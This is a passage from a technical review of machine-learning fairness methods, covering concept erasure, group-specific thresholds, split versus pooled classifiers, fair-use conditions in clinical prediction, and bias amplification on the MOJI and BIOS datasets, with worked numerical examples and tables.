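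TC-LEACE, an alternative to LEACE, removes only the average differences between groups within each class. With TC-LEACE, the linear detector's AUROC recovered to 0.865. A model given the diagnosis could detect the tube about as well after TC-LEACE (AUROC 0.767) as after LEACE (0.771). Neither method stopped nonlinear recovery.

The X-ray example is extreme because few demographic groups are so strongly correlated with a label. On CelebA, where most correlations were weak, ordinary erasure reduced performance only slightly, and TC-LEACE was clearly better only on the most strongly correlated pairs. He et al. measured how well models rank people, which doesn't directly give the gap in true positive rates at a chosen cut-off.

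### The most accurate rule uses group-specific cut-offs

Even with perfect erasure of group information, a rule can't be more accurate than one that uses the group well, at least when the fairness requirement is a limit on the difference between two groups' selection rates. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the most accurate rule within this limit estimates each person's probability of a positive label and applies a separate cut-off to each group.

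Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given all their features and their group. Let d be 1 if the organisation hires the applicant and 0 otherwise. The expected accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 − P(qualified) + 2 · E[d · (p − 0.5)]

Only the last term depends on the decisions, and hiring someone contributes more to it when their p is higher. If the organisation has fixed the share it hires from each group, it maximises expected accuracy by hiring the people with the highest p in each group, which means using one cut-off per group. Any other rule with the same two selection rates must replace someone above a cut-off with someone below it, which lowers expected accuracy. A group-blind rule can match this accuracy only if it selects the same people.

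Suppose four women applying to a company have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being qualified, and four men have 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The company wants to hire the same share of women and men.

| Rule | Women hired | Men hired | Expected correct decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 0.5, unequal rates | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Cut-offs of 0.4 for women, 0.5 for men | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 5.8 |
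| Group-blind rule that rewards long hair | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 5.4 |

The last rule hires the right number of women, but it picks the third because of her long hair, over a better female candidate with short hair.

Lipton and colleagues produced this effect with 2,000 simulated applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which was irrelevant to the job. They applied an existing group-blind method that uses gender labels in training to equalise hiring rates. It nearly equalised the rates by rewarding long hair. The method rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

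The researchers found a milder version in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. Using the group-blind method to correct the bias turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose features were more typical of male applicants.

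The unconstrained classifier admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The group-blind method raised this to at most 77.6%, and separate cut-offs for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy. Separate cut-offs could reach almost 100% by giving up less than one more percentage point of accuracy. They also keep the order of candidates within each group the same, and an organisation can choose them so that no woman loses a place she would otherwise have had.

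### How far the proof reaches

The theorem also applies to erasure. A classifier that uses an erased representation is still a function of the person's other features, so it can't be more accurate than the best group-specific cut-offs with the same selection rates.

However, the theorem assumes that the organisation knows p exactly. In practice a model must estimate p, and Lipton and colleagues note that unrepresentative data can make p difficult to estimate. If the estimates are much worse for women, separate cut-offs can equalise selection rates without selecting the best-qualified women.

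The theorem also doesn't imply that a model needs separate encoders for each group. In the hair example, the probability of being hired depended only on experience, so a pooled model could estimate it without knowing anyone's gender. The organisation would need gender only to choose the cut-off. Separate encoders might help estimate p if the same features mean different things in different groups, but the theorem takes p as given.

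The proof concerns selection rates, so it applies to demographic parity or a looser version of it. Lipton and colleagues show that the best rule has the same form when false positive rates must be equal, but say their main results don't apply directly to equal opportunity. The theorem also doesn't establish whether selection rates should be equal.

### Fairness training can make the group easier to detect

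In the hair example, the designer hides gender from the model while asking for equal outcomes. Under the same conditions, deep networks can reconstruct the group internally. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained group-blind image classifiers on CelebA with a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises differences between the groups' average predictions.

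The researchers chose nine attributes and tested all 72 ways of using one as the task and another as the protected attribute. For each combination, they trained networks with 12 strengths of the regulariser and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the protected attribute from the last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, the classifier tended to be more accurate when the regulariser was stronger, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, the classifier's accuracy in predicting gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

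A network that can tell the groups apart can adjust each group's scores to make the averages more equal. To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that makes the adjustment explicitly, with one output, f(x), that predicts the task label and another, g(x), that predicts the group. The final score is f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are constants chosen to balance accuracy and equal selection rates. If g is accurate, this is close to giving each group its own cut-off.

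With suitable constants, this formula matched the decisions of the regularised attractiveness classifier about as well as retraining that classifier from a different random start. The researchers then replaced each person's group output with the typical output for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest models, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. It changed few decisions when the regulariser had only slightly reduced the difference in selection rates. Lohaus and colleagues draw legal conclusions from these results, because a network can treat people differently by gender without receiving gender as an input.

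They don't expect the same result from methods that erase the attribute, because those methods train the final representation to contain no information about it. They didn't test this, and they leave open whether such networks might still separate the groups in earlier layers. They also note that erasure methods typically lose more accuracy, because making every later classifier fair is harder than making one fair.

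### When a language model should distinguish between groups

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups, so a model that always ignores group membership will get them wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not to women. The paper reviews 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and finds that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating every group identically.

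Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. The correct answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats both groups the same in the other half. Four sets ask about facts, such as when US law allows a religious employer to consider religion. The other four ask questions that depend on values, such as which group a programme to increase representation in an occupation should help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably dispute the values in these four sets.

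Among questions that require distinguishing between groups, difference awareness is the share on which the model chooses the right group. Contextual awareness falls when the model distinguishes between groups where it shouldn't. For example, a model that chooses the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that require a distinction has a difference awareness of 0.6. If it also singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 questions that require equal treatment, its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75.

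The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on either of the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told a model to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to also make them where they shouldn't.

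More recent work suggests that models may be capable of difference awareness but not use it by default. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based question sets. In its two-step method, a model first decides whether a question calls for equal or different treatment and then answers it. This method produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. But giving models the correct answer to the first step didn't always improve the final answer.

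These results are evidence against a general rule that language models should be blind to group information. They are weaker evidence about classifiers such as those for BIOS, because the questions name the groups and ask the model to reason about them. A classifier that labels a biography is not asked to do this, and gender may be irrelevant to the correct label.

### The case for erasure

Erasure has a practical advantage over group-specific cut-offs and encoders because it doesn't need the attribute at prediction time. An employer who has never asked applicants about their race can't apply a different cut-off to each race, but can use a classifier from which someone else has removed information about race.

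Erasure also works best where group and label are uncorrelated. Elazar and Goldberg prove that if both groups and both classes are evenly balanced, a classifier that contains no information about the group satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity at once. They add that removing all the information is difficult in practice. The conflict that He and colleagues describe for correlated data doesn't arise in this balanced case.

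Erasure has another advantage: it aims to protect every later use of a representation. A group-specific cut-off corrects only one decision, made by an organisation that has chosen to correct it. A hospital that shares representations of X-rays with other researchers can't control which classifiers they train, but removing sensitive information first may prevent uses the hospital never anticipated.

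*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that later users may recover a hidden protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it in every population. A representation that hides the group well among one university's applicants may therefore not hide it among another's. Where nonlinear recovery is a concern, He and colleagues recommend nonlinear erasure within each class or controls on access to the representations and their use.

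## When do separate parameters help a group, and when do they hurt it?

Separate parameters help a group if features relate to labels differently for its members and the training data include enough of them to learn the difference. If the groups are alike, or the group is small, a separate model often makes more mistakes about its members than a pooled model. Giving a model each person's group can also improve its overall accuracy while making it less accurate for some groups.

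### The benefit of splitting

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare the best possible group-blind model with the best possible separate models, one for each group. Let y_g(x) be the true probability that a member of group g with features x has a positive label. The loss L_g(h) is the average distance between y_g(x) and the score h(x) that model h gives to members of group g. The benefit of splitting is:

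benefit = min_h max_g L_g(h) − max_g min_h L_g(h)

The first term is the worst-off group's loss under the group-blind model that minimizes that loss. The second term is the worst-off group's loss when each group uses the model that is best for it.

With unlimited data, separate parameters never hurt a group. Each group's model could be a copy of the group-blind model, so the best model for a group is at least as good for that group as the group-blind one.

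Suppose women and men have identical features, but the true probability of a positive label is 0.2 for every woman and 0.8 for every man. The best group-blind model gives everyone the same score s, so its loss is s − 0.2 for women and 0.8 − s for men. The larger loss is smallest at s = 0.5, where both losses are 0.3. Separate models give women 0.2 and men 0.8 and have no loss, so the benefit of separating them is 0.3. In general, if two groups have identical features, the benefit is half the average difference between their true probabilities.

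The table shows how the benefit changes in this example.

| How well the features reveal the group | True probability, women and men | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.30 |
| For 90% of people | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.06 |
| For everyone | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 |
| Not at all | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, one feature is A for 90% of women and B for 90% of men. A group-blind model can give 0.2 to everyone with A and 0.8 to everyone with B. Its score is wrong by 0.6 for a tenth of each group, for an average loss of 0.06. In the third row, the features always identify the group, so a group-blind model can treat women and men differently without being given their group. In the last row, one model is right for everybody. Separate parameters therefore help most when groups have similar features but differ in how those features relate to labels.

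Measuring the worst-off group's loss matters because an average over the whole population can hide how much a small group would gain from separate parameters. If men made up 2% of the population in the first row, the group-blind model with the lowest average loss would give everyone a score of 0.2. Its loss would be 0.6 for men but only 0.012 on average.

These results assume that the group-blind model can take any form. Simpler models can gain from splitting even when the group can be inferred from the features. Suppose a feature's values lie close to −10 in one group, where those above −10 have positive labels, and close to 10 in the other, where those below 10 have positive labels. A model with a single cut-off is wrong about at least half of one group, while a model that can predict positive labels for values between −10 and 10 is right about nearly everyone. Wang and colleagues conjecture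 that more flexible models generally gain less from splitting when both the features and their links to the labels differ between groups.

### What changes when data are limited

With limited data, separate parameters can hurt a group. Suppose 30% of a small group and 25% of a large group have a positive label, and a model has to estimate the small group's rate. The training data include 2,500 members of the large group. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of three estimates, in percentage points.

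| Members of the small group in the data | Small group only | Everyone counted equally | Others counted as 1/30 of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

With 25 members, the pooled estimate is better, even though it is centred on the wrong rate, because the separate estimate depends so much on chance. The two are about equally good at 90 members, and the separate estimate is better at 400.

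Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. The benefit can't exceed the share of people about whom the two groups' trained classifiers disagree, plus a penalty for limited data. The penalty is roughly proportional to √(D/n), where n is the size of the smaller group and D measures how flexible the type of model is. Halving the penalty takes about four times as much data.

The formula explains the pattern but is too conservative for a designer to use in deciding whether to split. For a D of 10, 1,000 people in the smaller group and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 1.7, although the loss can't exceed 1.

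The researchers also compared group-blind and separate classifiers on 40 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. They used the first feature with two values as a stand-in for the protected attribute. Separate classifiers helped little where the two groups' best classifiers were similar. They helped a lot on two datasets where the best classifiers were different but the features were similar. Where both the classifiers and the features were different, separate logistic regressions always helped noticeably, but separate decision trees sometimes helped little, which fits the conjecture about flexible models. Every group had at least 8,000 examples, so the test couldn't show how separate classifiers harm small groups.

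On BIOS, where the groups are real, splitting made almost no difference. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, found that separate classifiers for women and men changed accuracy from 79.89% to 79.87% and the root mean square gap from 15.65 to 15.61 points. The gap grew in 39% of the professions. Splitting may have had so little effect because most words are equally good evidence of a profession for women and men, or because the text already reveals enough about gender. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

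Zhu and colleagues propose that a method for reducing bias should "do no harm", meaning it shouldn't lower the true positive rate of the group that was already worse off. Iterative nullspace projection reduced the gap on BIOS to 12.11 points but lowered the average true positive rate by 1.7 points for women and 1.9 for men. Separate classifiers lowered these rates by at most 0.03 points but left the gap almost unchanged.

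### Borrowing data from other groups

In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) propose training a separate, "decoupled" classifier for each group while still learning from the other groups' data.

They first show how much accuracy a linear model can lose when the group label only shifts its intercept. Suppose a positive value of a feature means a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. With two groups and two values, there are four cases. Any single linear classifier gets at least one of them wrong, even with the group label as an input, so its error rate is at least 25% if the cases are equally common. Two linear classifiers, one for each group, get all four right.

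Dwork and colleagues define the cost of coupling as the largest loss that sharing parameters across groups can cause in any population. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. The benefit of splitting instead measures how much better separate models do than a group-blind model in one population.

Their method has three steps:

1. For each group, train several classifiers that make different numbers of positive decisions.
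2. List every combination that has one classifier for each group.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest "joint loss", a formula in which the designer weighs errors against differences between groups.

If the joint loss puts too much weight on equality, it can fall when a model gets worse. Suppose the joint loss is (1 − λ) times the sum of two groups' error rates plus λ times the difference between them. With λ = 0.8, error rates of 10% and 30% give a joint loss of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24. Raising the first group's error rate to 30% lowers the joint loss to 0.12, although neither group is better off. This can't happen if λ is at most 0.5.

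To borrow data, the method counts each training example from outside the group as a fraction θ of an example from inside it. The classifier for group k minimises:

errors in group k + θ × errors in the other groups

Setting θ to 0 gives a fully separate classifier, and setting it to 1 counts everyone equally. The last column of the table with 25 and 400 members uses a θ of 1/30, which gives a lower typical error than either extreme. In practice, the designer tries several values and keeps the one that produces the fewest errors on group members held out from training.

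Borrowing matters less as a group grows. Dwork and colleagues derive a guarantee on the classifier's error that is strongest at θ = 0 once the number of examples from the group reaches:

n_k ≥ (2 / Δ²) × ln(2|C| / δ)

Here |C| is the number of classifiers the method can choose from, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and Δ limits how much one classifier's advantage over another can vary between groups. With 1,000 classifiers, a δ of 0.05 and a Δ of 0.1, the group needs about 2,100 examples. Lowering Δ to 0.05 raises this to about 8,500, because data from other groups remain useful for longer when the groups are more similar.

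The researchers tested linear regression on more than 40 OpenML datasets, with groups as small as 100 examples. Compared with a group-blind model, decoupling with borrowed data reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. Decoupled models without borrowed data did significantly worse on some datasets than a single model that received the group as an input.

Dwork and colleagues trained classifiers to find people in suits in photographs, using 462 images of men in suits and only 44 of women in suits. The top ten women chosen by a single classifier included one in a tuxedo, which men more typically wear. Adding gender as an input didn't change the top ten, but training a separate classifier for women replaced two of the images. Both approaches were 94.5% accurate. The researchers describe the example as anecdotal.

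The gated model has no setting like θ, so training determines how much each group relies on the shared encoder.

### Does every group gain?

A group that gives a model personal information could reasonably expect better predictions in return. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) expresses this expectation as two guarantees. "Rationality" means that a group prefers its own model to a pooled model that ignores group membership, and "envy-freeness" means that it prefers its own model to any other group's.

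Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn these guarantees into "fair use" conditions for any model that uses group attributes:

R_g(h_0) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0

R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every other group g′

R_g is the error rate for members of group g. The generic model h_0 receives no group attributes, h_g is the group-conditioned model given the correct group label, and h_g′ is the same model given another group's label. If both conditions hold, members of every group do best on average by reporting their group truthfully. If either fails for a group, its members would on average get more accurate predictions by withholding their group or giving a false one.

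Checking the conditions requires training only one more model, the generic one. For the second condition, the auditor reruns the existing model with the wrong group labels. A proper test uses people who weren't in the training data and accounts for chance, especially in small groups.

Suriyakumar and colleagues give the example of a logistic regression that screens 1,152 patients for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The table compares its training error with and without sex and age group as inputs.

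| Group | Patients | Generic model | With sex and age | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −1.0 |

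Despite the overall improvement, errors increase for women over 60 and men under 30. The increases are small in absolute terms, equivalent to about three more errors among the older women and one among the younger men. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the pattern also appears in test data.

The table shows training error, so overfitting can't be the explanation. A more likely cause is that the model adds one number to a patient's score for sex and another for age group, so it can't represent effects specific to a combination of the two. In an invented example, 25 young men and 25 older women have positive labels, while 24 young women and 27 older men have negative ones. A generic model that labels everyone negative makes 50 errors. The best linear model with sex and age as inputs makes only 24, but it misclassifies all the young women, whom the generic model classified correctly.

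Adding a separate input for each combination of sex and age would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't be enough if a symptom needed a different weight in one group.

### Results on clinical data

The researchers tested three ways of using group attributes on six clinical datasets: separate inputs for each attribute, an input for each combination of attributes, and a separate model for each combination. For logistic regression with separate inputs for each attribute, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in its error rate on four of the six datasets. The researchers made 16 to 36 comparisons per dataset at a 10% significance level, so chance alone would produce some violations without a correction for multiple comparisons.

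Fully separate models produced larger gains but also larger losses. The table shows how much they reduced logistic regression's test error compared with the generic model. Negative numbers mean the error rose.

| Dataset | Patients | Groups | Everyone (points) | Best result for a group | Worst result for a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
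| Cardiac patients, eICU | 1,341 | 4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC | 5,289 | 4 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, SAPS | 7,797 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
| Mortality, MIMIC | 25,366 | 6 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |

The losses tend to be smaller in the larger datasets, as the theory predicts. SAPS is the exception, but its groups combine age with HIV status, so the groups with HIV may be very small. The heart disease results are weak evidence in either direction. The test set included only a fifth of the patients, about nine per group, so a single patient could change a group's error rate by about 11 percentage points.

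No approach avoided harm on every dataset. For the eICU patients, adding an input for each combination of sex and age removed a violation for older men but created one for older women.

The researchers predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis. Using sex and race as inputs reduced the overall error by 1.4 percentage points to 27.1%. But it raised the error by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" racial group, and both increases were statistically significant. Men in the "other" group would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported a different race.

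Black women gained 3.5 points from the group inputs, yet the model still had an error rate of 55.5% for them. About half the patients died, so tossing a coin would have been more accurate. A separate model reduced their error by more than 30 points. A model can therefore meet the fair-use conditions and still not be good enough for a group, because the conditions only require it to do at least as well as specific alternatives.

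The conditions also don't require the gap between groups to shrink. If one group gains ten points and another gains one, both conditions can hold while the gap widens. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that the conditions describe averages over a group and don't guarantee better predictions for every member. They also assume that people want accurate predictions, but a person may prefer a particular decision to an accurate prediction.

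### Using group-specific parts only where they help

A natural response is to give each group whichever model works best for it. In the kidney case, assigning the generic model to the two harmed groups of men removes the harm and keeps the other groups' gains. A designer could also include separate models among the choices.

FairSDE, short for Fair Selective Demographic Experts, automates this for images. Tan and colleagues first train a shared encoder to produce representations in which groups are easy to distinguish. Like adversarial erasure, FairSDE uses a discriminator that predicts the group, but it trains the encoder to make that prediction easier rather than harder. The method also learns a "virtual center" for each combination of group and class, such as older patients with malignant skin lesions. Training pulls the representations of these patients' images towards their center and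 pushes them away from the other centers. Each group's "expert" consists of the representation and the group's own output layer.

The no-harm selection compares each expert with an ordinary pooled model on a validation set, which is data set aside from training. Tan and colleagues use two versions of the selection:

- The greedy version gives each group whichever model performs better for it.
- The integer programming version looks for the combination with the smallest gap in performance between groups, with some weight on overall performance. It excludes any combination that makes a group worse off than the pooled model does.

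The second version may withhold an improvement from a group that is already better off. In one test on glaucoma images, the experts had AUROCs of 82.17 and 83.13 for the two sexes (on a scale where 100 is perfect), compared with 80.45 and 82.02 for the pooled model. The selection used the expert for the first group and the pooled model for the second. Neither group did worse than under the pooled model, and the difference between them fell to 0.15 points, but the second group scored 1.11 points lower than it would have with its expert.

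The table shows the average AUROC over three runs on medical images. Each cell gives the result for everyone, then for the worst-off group. Where FairSDE's two versions differ, its results for everyone are from the greedy version.

| Task and groups | Pooled model | Separate output layers | FairSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | 84.1 / 82.8 | 83.6 / 82.2 | 84.8 / 83.5 |
| Skin lesions, age | 84.1 / 75.1 | 83.9 / 73.7 | 84.6 / 76.0 |
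| Chest X-rays, race | 82.3 / 81.7 | 82.3 / 81.9 | 82.4 / 82.2 |
| Glaucoma, sex | 81.6 / 80.5 | 84.4 / 84.2 | 82.3 / 81.2 |
| Glaucoma, race | 82.6 / 78.1 | 84.8 / 80.4 | 82.8 / 78.6 |

Across these tasks and others on faces, FairSDE was the only tested method whose average results consistently matched or beat the pooled model's. Separate output layers alone harmed the worst-off group on the skin lesion data, but did clearly better than FairSDE on the glaucoma data, where the groups were about equally large. Some of FairSDE's gains are too small to be convincing. For glaucoma with patients grouped by race, its overall improvement was 0.2 points, while its results had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs.

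### How far can a small validation set be trusted?

The no-harm selection guarantees no harm only on the validation data. The glaucoma dataset has 300 validation patients, about 150 of each sex. Over three runs, the greedy version made six choices between an expert and the pooled model, and two of them were wrong on the test data. One kept the pooled model for a group whose expert was 0.4 points better, and the other gave a group an expert that was 0.14 points worse than the pooled model.

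Such errors are likely when the models perform similarly. Suppose two models disagree about 10% of patients, and one is truly more accurate by 1 percentage point. In a sample of 150 patients, they would disagree about roughly 15, and the worse model would score higher about a third of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 2,700 validation patients in each group.

The mistakes in this example do little harm because the models are almost equally good. A larger danger is that an expert trained on few people performs well on a few validation patients by chance, but badly for the group as a whole. A cautious designer could require clear evidence of a gain before using the expert. This would avoid some harm, but small groups would keep the pooled model more often, even when it works poorly for them.

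Tan and colleagues also assume that the validation data resemble the data the model will be used on. If the training and validation data share an accidental correlation between group and label, an expert that has learned this correlation will pass the check.

### Small and overlapping groups

Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups, which makes both training and auditing harder. The table shows the effect on an audit of 10,000 people if all groups are the same size. For each group, the last column counts one comparison with the generic model and one with each of the other groups' predictions.

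| Binary attributes | Groups | People per group | Fair-use comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 312 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 | 1,048,576 |

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. At a 5% significance level, 1,024 tests would produce about 51 false alarms if no group were harmed. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. Real groups also differ in size. In the sleep apnea data, the largest group had 447 patients and the smallest had 48.

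*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) examines how many attributes an audit can handle. It proves a lower limit on the probability of error for tests of whether every group gains at least some minimum amount. The paper treats a test as unreliable once this limit reaches 25%, half the error rate of guessing. As the number of attributes grows, the groups shrink until no test on the same data is reliable. An audit can handle more attributes when the models' results vary less from person to person.

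One way to limit the number of groups is to split only where it helps. Ustun and colleagues' method builds a tree that chooses attributes one at a time, guided by the preference guarantees. For example, it could give men one model and younger and older women separate ones, making three models instead of four. Wang and colleagues mention another option, which is to let people who belong to two overlapping groups choose either group's classifier. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, instead learn the groups from the data, without demographic labels.

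With any of these approaches, someone still has to decide which attributes to consider. Dwork and colleagues point out that the argument for separate classifiers doesn't determine how far to subdivide people. An audit by sex and age can't show that a model fails disabled women if nobody recorded disability.

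## Why can conditioning on group amplify bias in the data?

Giving a model each person's group makes it easier for the model to exploit any correlation between group and label in the training data. If the correlation is accidental, the model makes more mistakes about people who don't fit their group's pattern. Han and colleagues observed this when they trained the gated model without correcting for bias.

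### Results on MOJI and BIOS

MOJI's training set is balanced by sentiment and by dialect, but not by the combination of the two:

| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 40% | 10% |
| Standard American English | 10% | 40% |

In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. The test set has no such correlation. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* that each of the four combinations of dialect and sentiment makes up a quarter of the test tweets.

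Han and colleagues report these results for the ordinary network and the gated model:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOJI | Ungated | 71.6% | 31.0 |
| MOJI | Gated | 64.8% | 65.2 |
| BIOS | Ungated | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| BIOS | Gated | 82.4% | 19.2 |

On MOJI, gating more than doubled the gap and reduced accuracy by almost 7 points. On BIOS, the gap grew by 3.2 points and accuracy hardly changed. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations below 1 point, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Han and colleagues write that the gated model increased accuracy on both datasets, but their table shows a decrease on MOJI.

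### How the group label shifts a prediction

Suppose the words of a tweet are twice as common in sad tweets as in happy ones, whatever the dialect. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the tweet has a 33% chance of being happy. But in MOJI's training data, a tweet in African American English is four times as likely to be happy as sad. The odds that a tweet with these words is happy are then 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. For Standard American English the ratio is reversed, so the odds are 1/4 × 1/2, or 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

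Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of happy = evidence from the text + ln 4 (African American English)

log-odds of happy = evidence from the text − ln 4 (Standard American English)

The gated model can easily learn this shift of about 1.39 because each group encoder can add a constant to the score. The shift is correct for the training data, but in the test data both sentiments are equally common in each dialect, so the correct shift is zero.

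We can roughly estimate the damage with a simple calculation that is not from Han and colleagues' paper. Assume that a classifier using only the text is 75% accurate in either dialect, and that the evidence from the text is normally distributed. The 75% is plausible because Shen and colleagues reached about 76% with balanced training, which removes the correlation. The evidence then averages +0.91 for happy tweets and −0.91 for sad ones, with a standard deviation of 1.35.

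The model predicts "happy" when the log-odds are above zero. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the true positive rates for happy tweets are:

African American English: Φ((0.91 + 1.39) / 1.35) = Φ(1.70) = 96%

Standard American English: Φ((0.91 − 1.39) / 1.35) = Φ(−0.35) = 36%

For sad tweets, the two rates are reversed, so the gap is 59 points and accuracy on the balanced test set is the average of the two rates, 66%. These figures are close to the observed gap of 65.2 points and the observed accuracy of 64.8%.

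The same reasoning roughly predicts the ungated network's results. That network doesn't receive the dialect label, but it can partly infer the dialect from DeepMoji's output, from which Elazar and Goldberg recovered the label 84.7% of the time. Suppose the network infers the dialect correctly for 85% of tweets, independently of the evidence about sentiment. Then 71% of the training tweets it infers to be in African American English are happy, so the shift falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

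| What the model uses | Accuracy on the training mix | Accuracy on balanced data | Gap (points) | Observed accuracy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about sentiment only | 75% | 75% | 0 | |
| The same, plus inferred dialect | 79% | 71% | 28 | 71.6%, 31.0 (ungated) |
| The same, plus the dialect label | 84% | 66% | 59 | 64.8%, 65.2 (gated) |

Ordinary training optimises for accuracy on the training mix, so it favours the rule with the largest gap. A designer who tested the model on held-out tweets from the same mix would see higher accuracy and might conclude that the group label had helped.

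The shift does less damage when the text is clearer. If the text alone allowed 95% accuracy, the same calculation would give a gap of 9 points. At 65% accuracy, the gap would be 91 points, because the model's predictions would depend almost entirely on dialect.

The calculation assumes that the text is equally informative in both dialects and that the gated model gives each word the same weight for both groups, though a network could learn different weights. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested the role of the correlation more directly by varying the share of happy training tweets in African American English from 20% to 80% while keeping the test set the same. The accuracy and gap of an ordinary ungated network changed greatly. When they removed the correlation and varied only the share of happy tweets, gaps of about 10 to 18 points remained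 in all the models they tested, so the correlation isn't the only cause.

In their paper on the gated model, Han and colleagues also tried reweighting the training data until the correlation was slightly reversed. This narrowed the ungated network's gap more than removing the correlation did, but it didn't help the gated model, which they say "just amplifies the training biases".

### Models learn the easier signal first

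Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) provide evidence in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a model relies more on group when group is easier to recognise than class. They sorted the images of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, into two arbitrary classes. They then inverted some, as in a photographic negative, and treated inverted and normal images as two groups. A network can recognise inversion with 96% accuracy, so group is easy to detect.

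In one experiment, 80% of the images in one class and 20% in the other were inverted, the same skew as in MOJI. Early in training, the network was very accurate on images that fitted this pattern and very inaccurate on the rest. Its predictions exaggerated the link between group and class most at this stage. The exaggeration faded as the network learned to recognise the objects, but increased slightly again near the end of training.

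The researchers then swapped the roles, so the network predicted inversion and the object determined the group. Early in training, its predictions were now less tied to group than the labels were. In another test, they blended two photographs into one image, with one determining the class and the other the group. The network's predictions weakened the link between class and group when the group photograph was faint and exaggerated it when the group photograph was much easier to see than the class photograph.

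A group label is an extremely easy signal to use because the model receives it directly and doesn't have to recognise it from other features. This fits the MOJI results, where the sentiment of a tweet is often hard to determine from its text. However, Hall and colleagues tested only images with two classes and two artificial groups, and they didn't give any network the group as an input.

### Is the model's size to blame?

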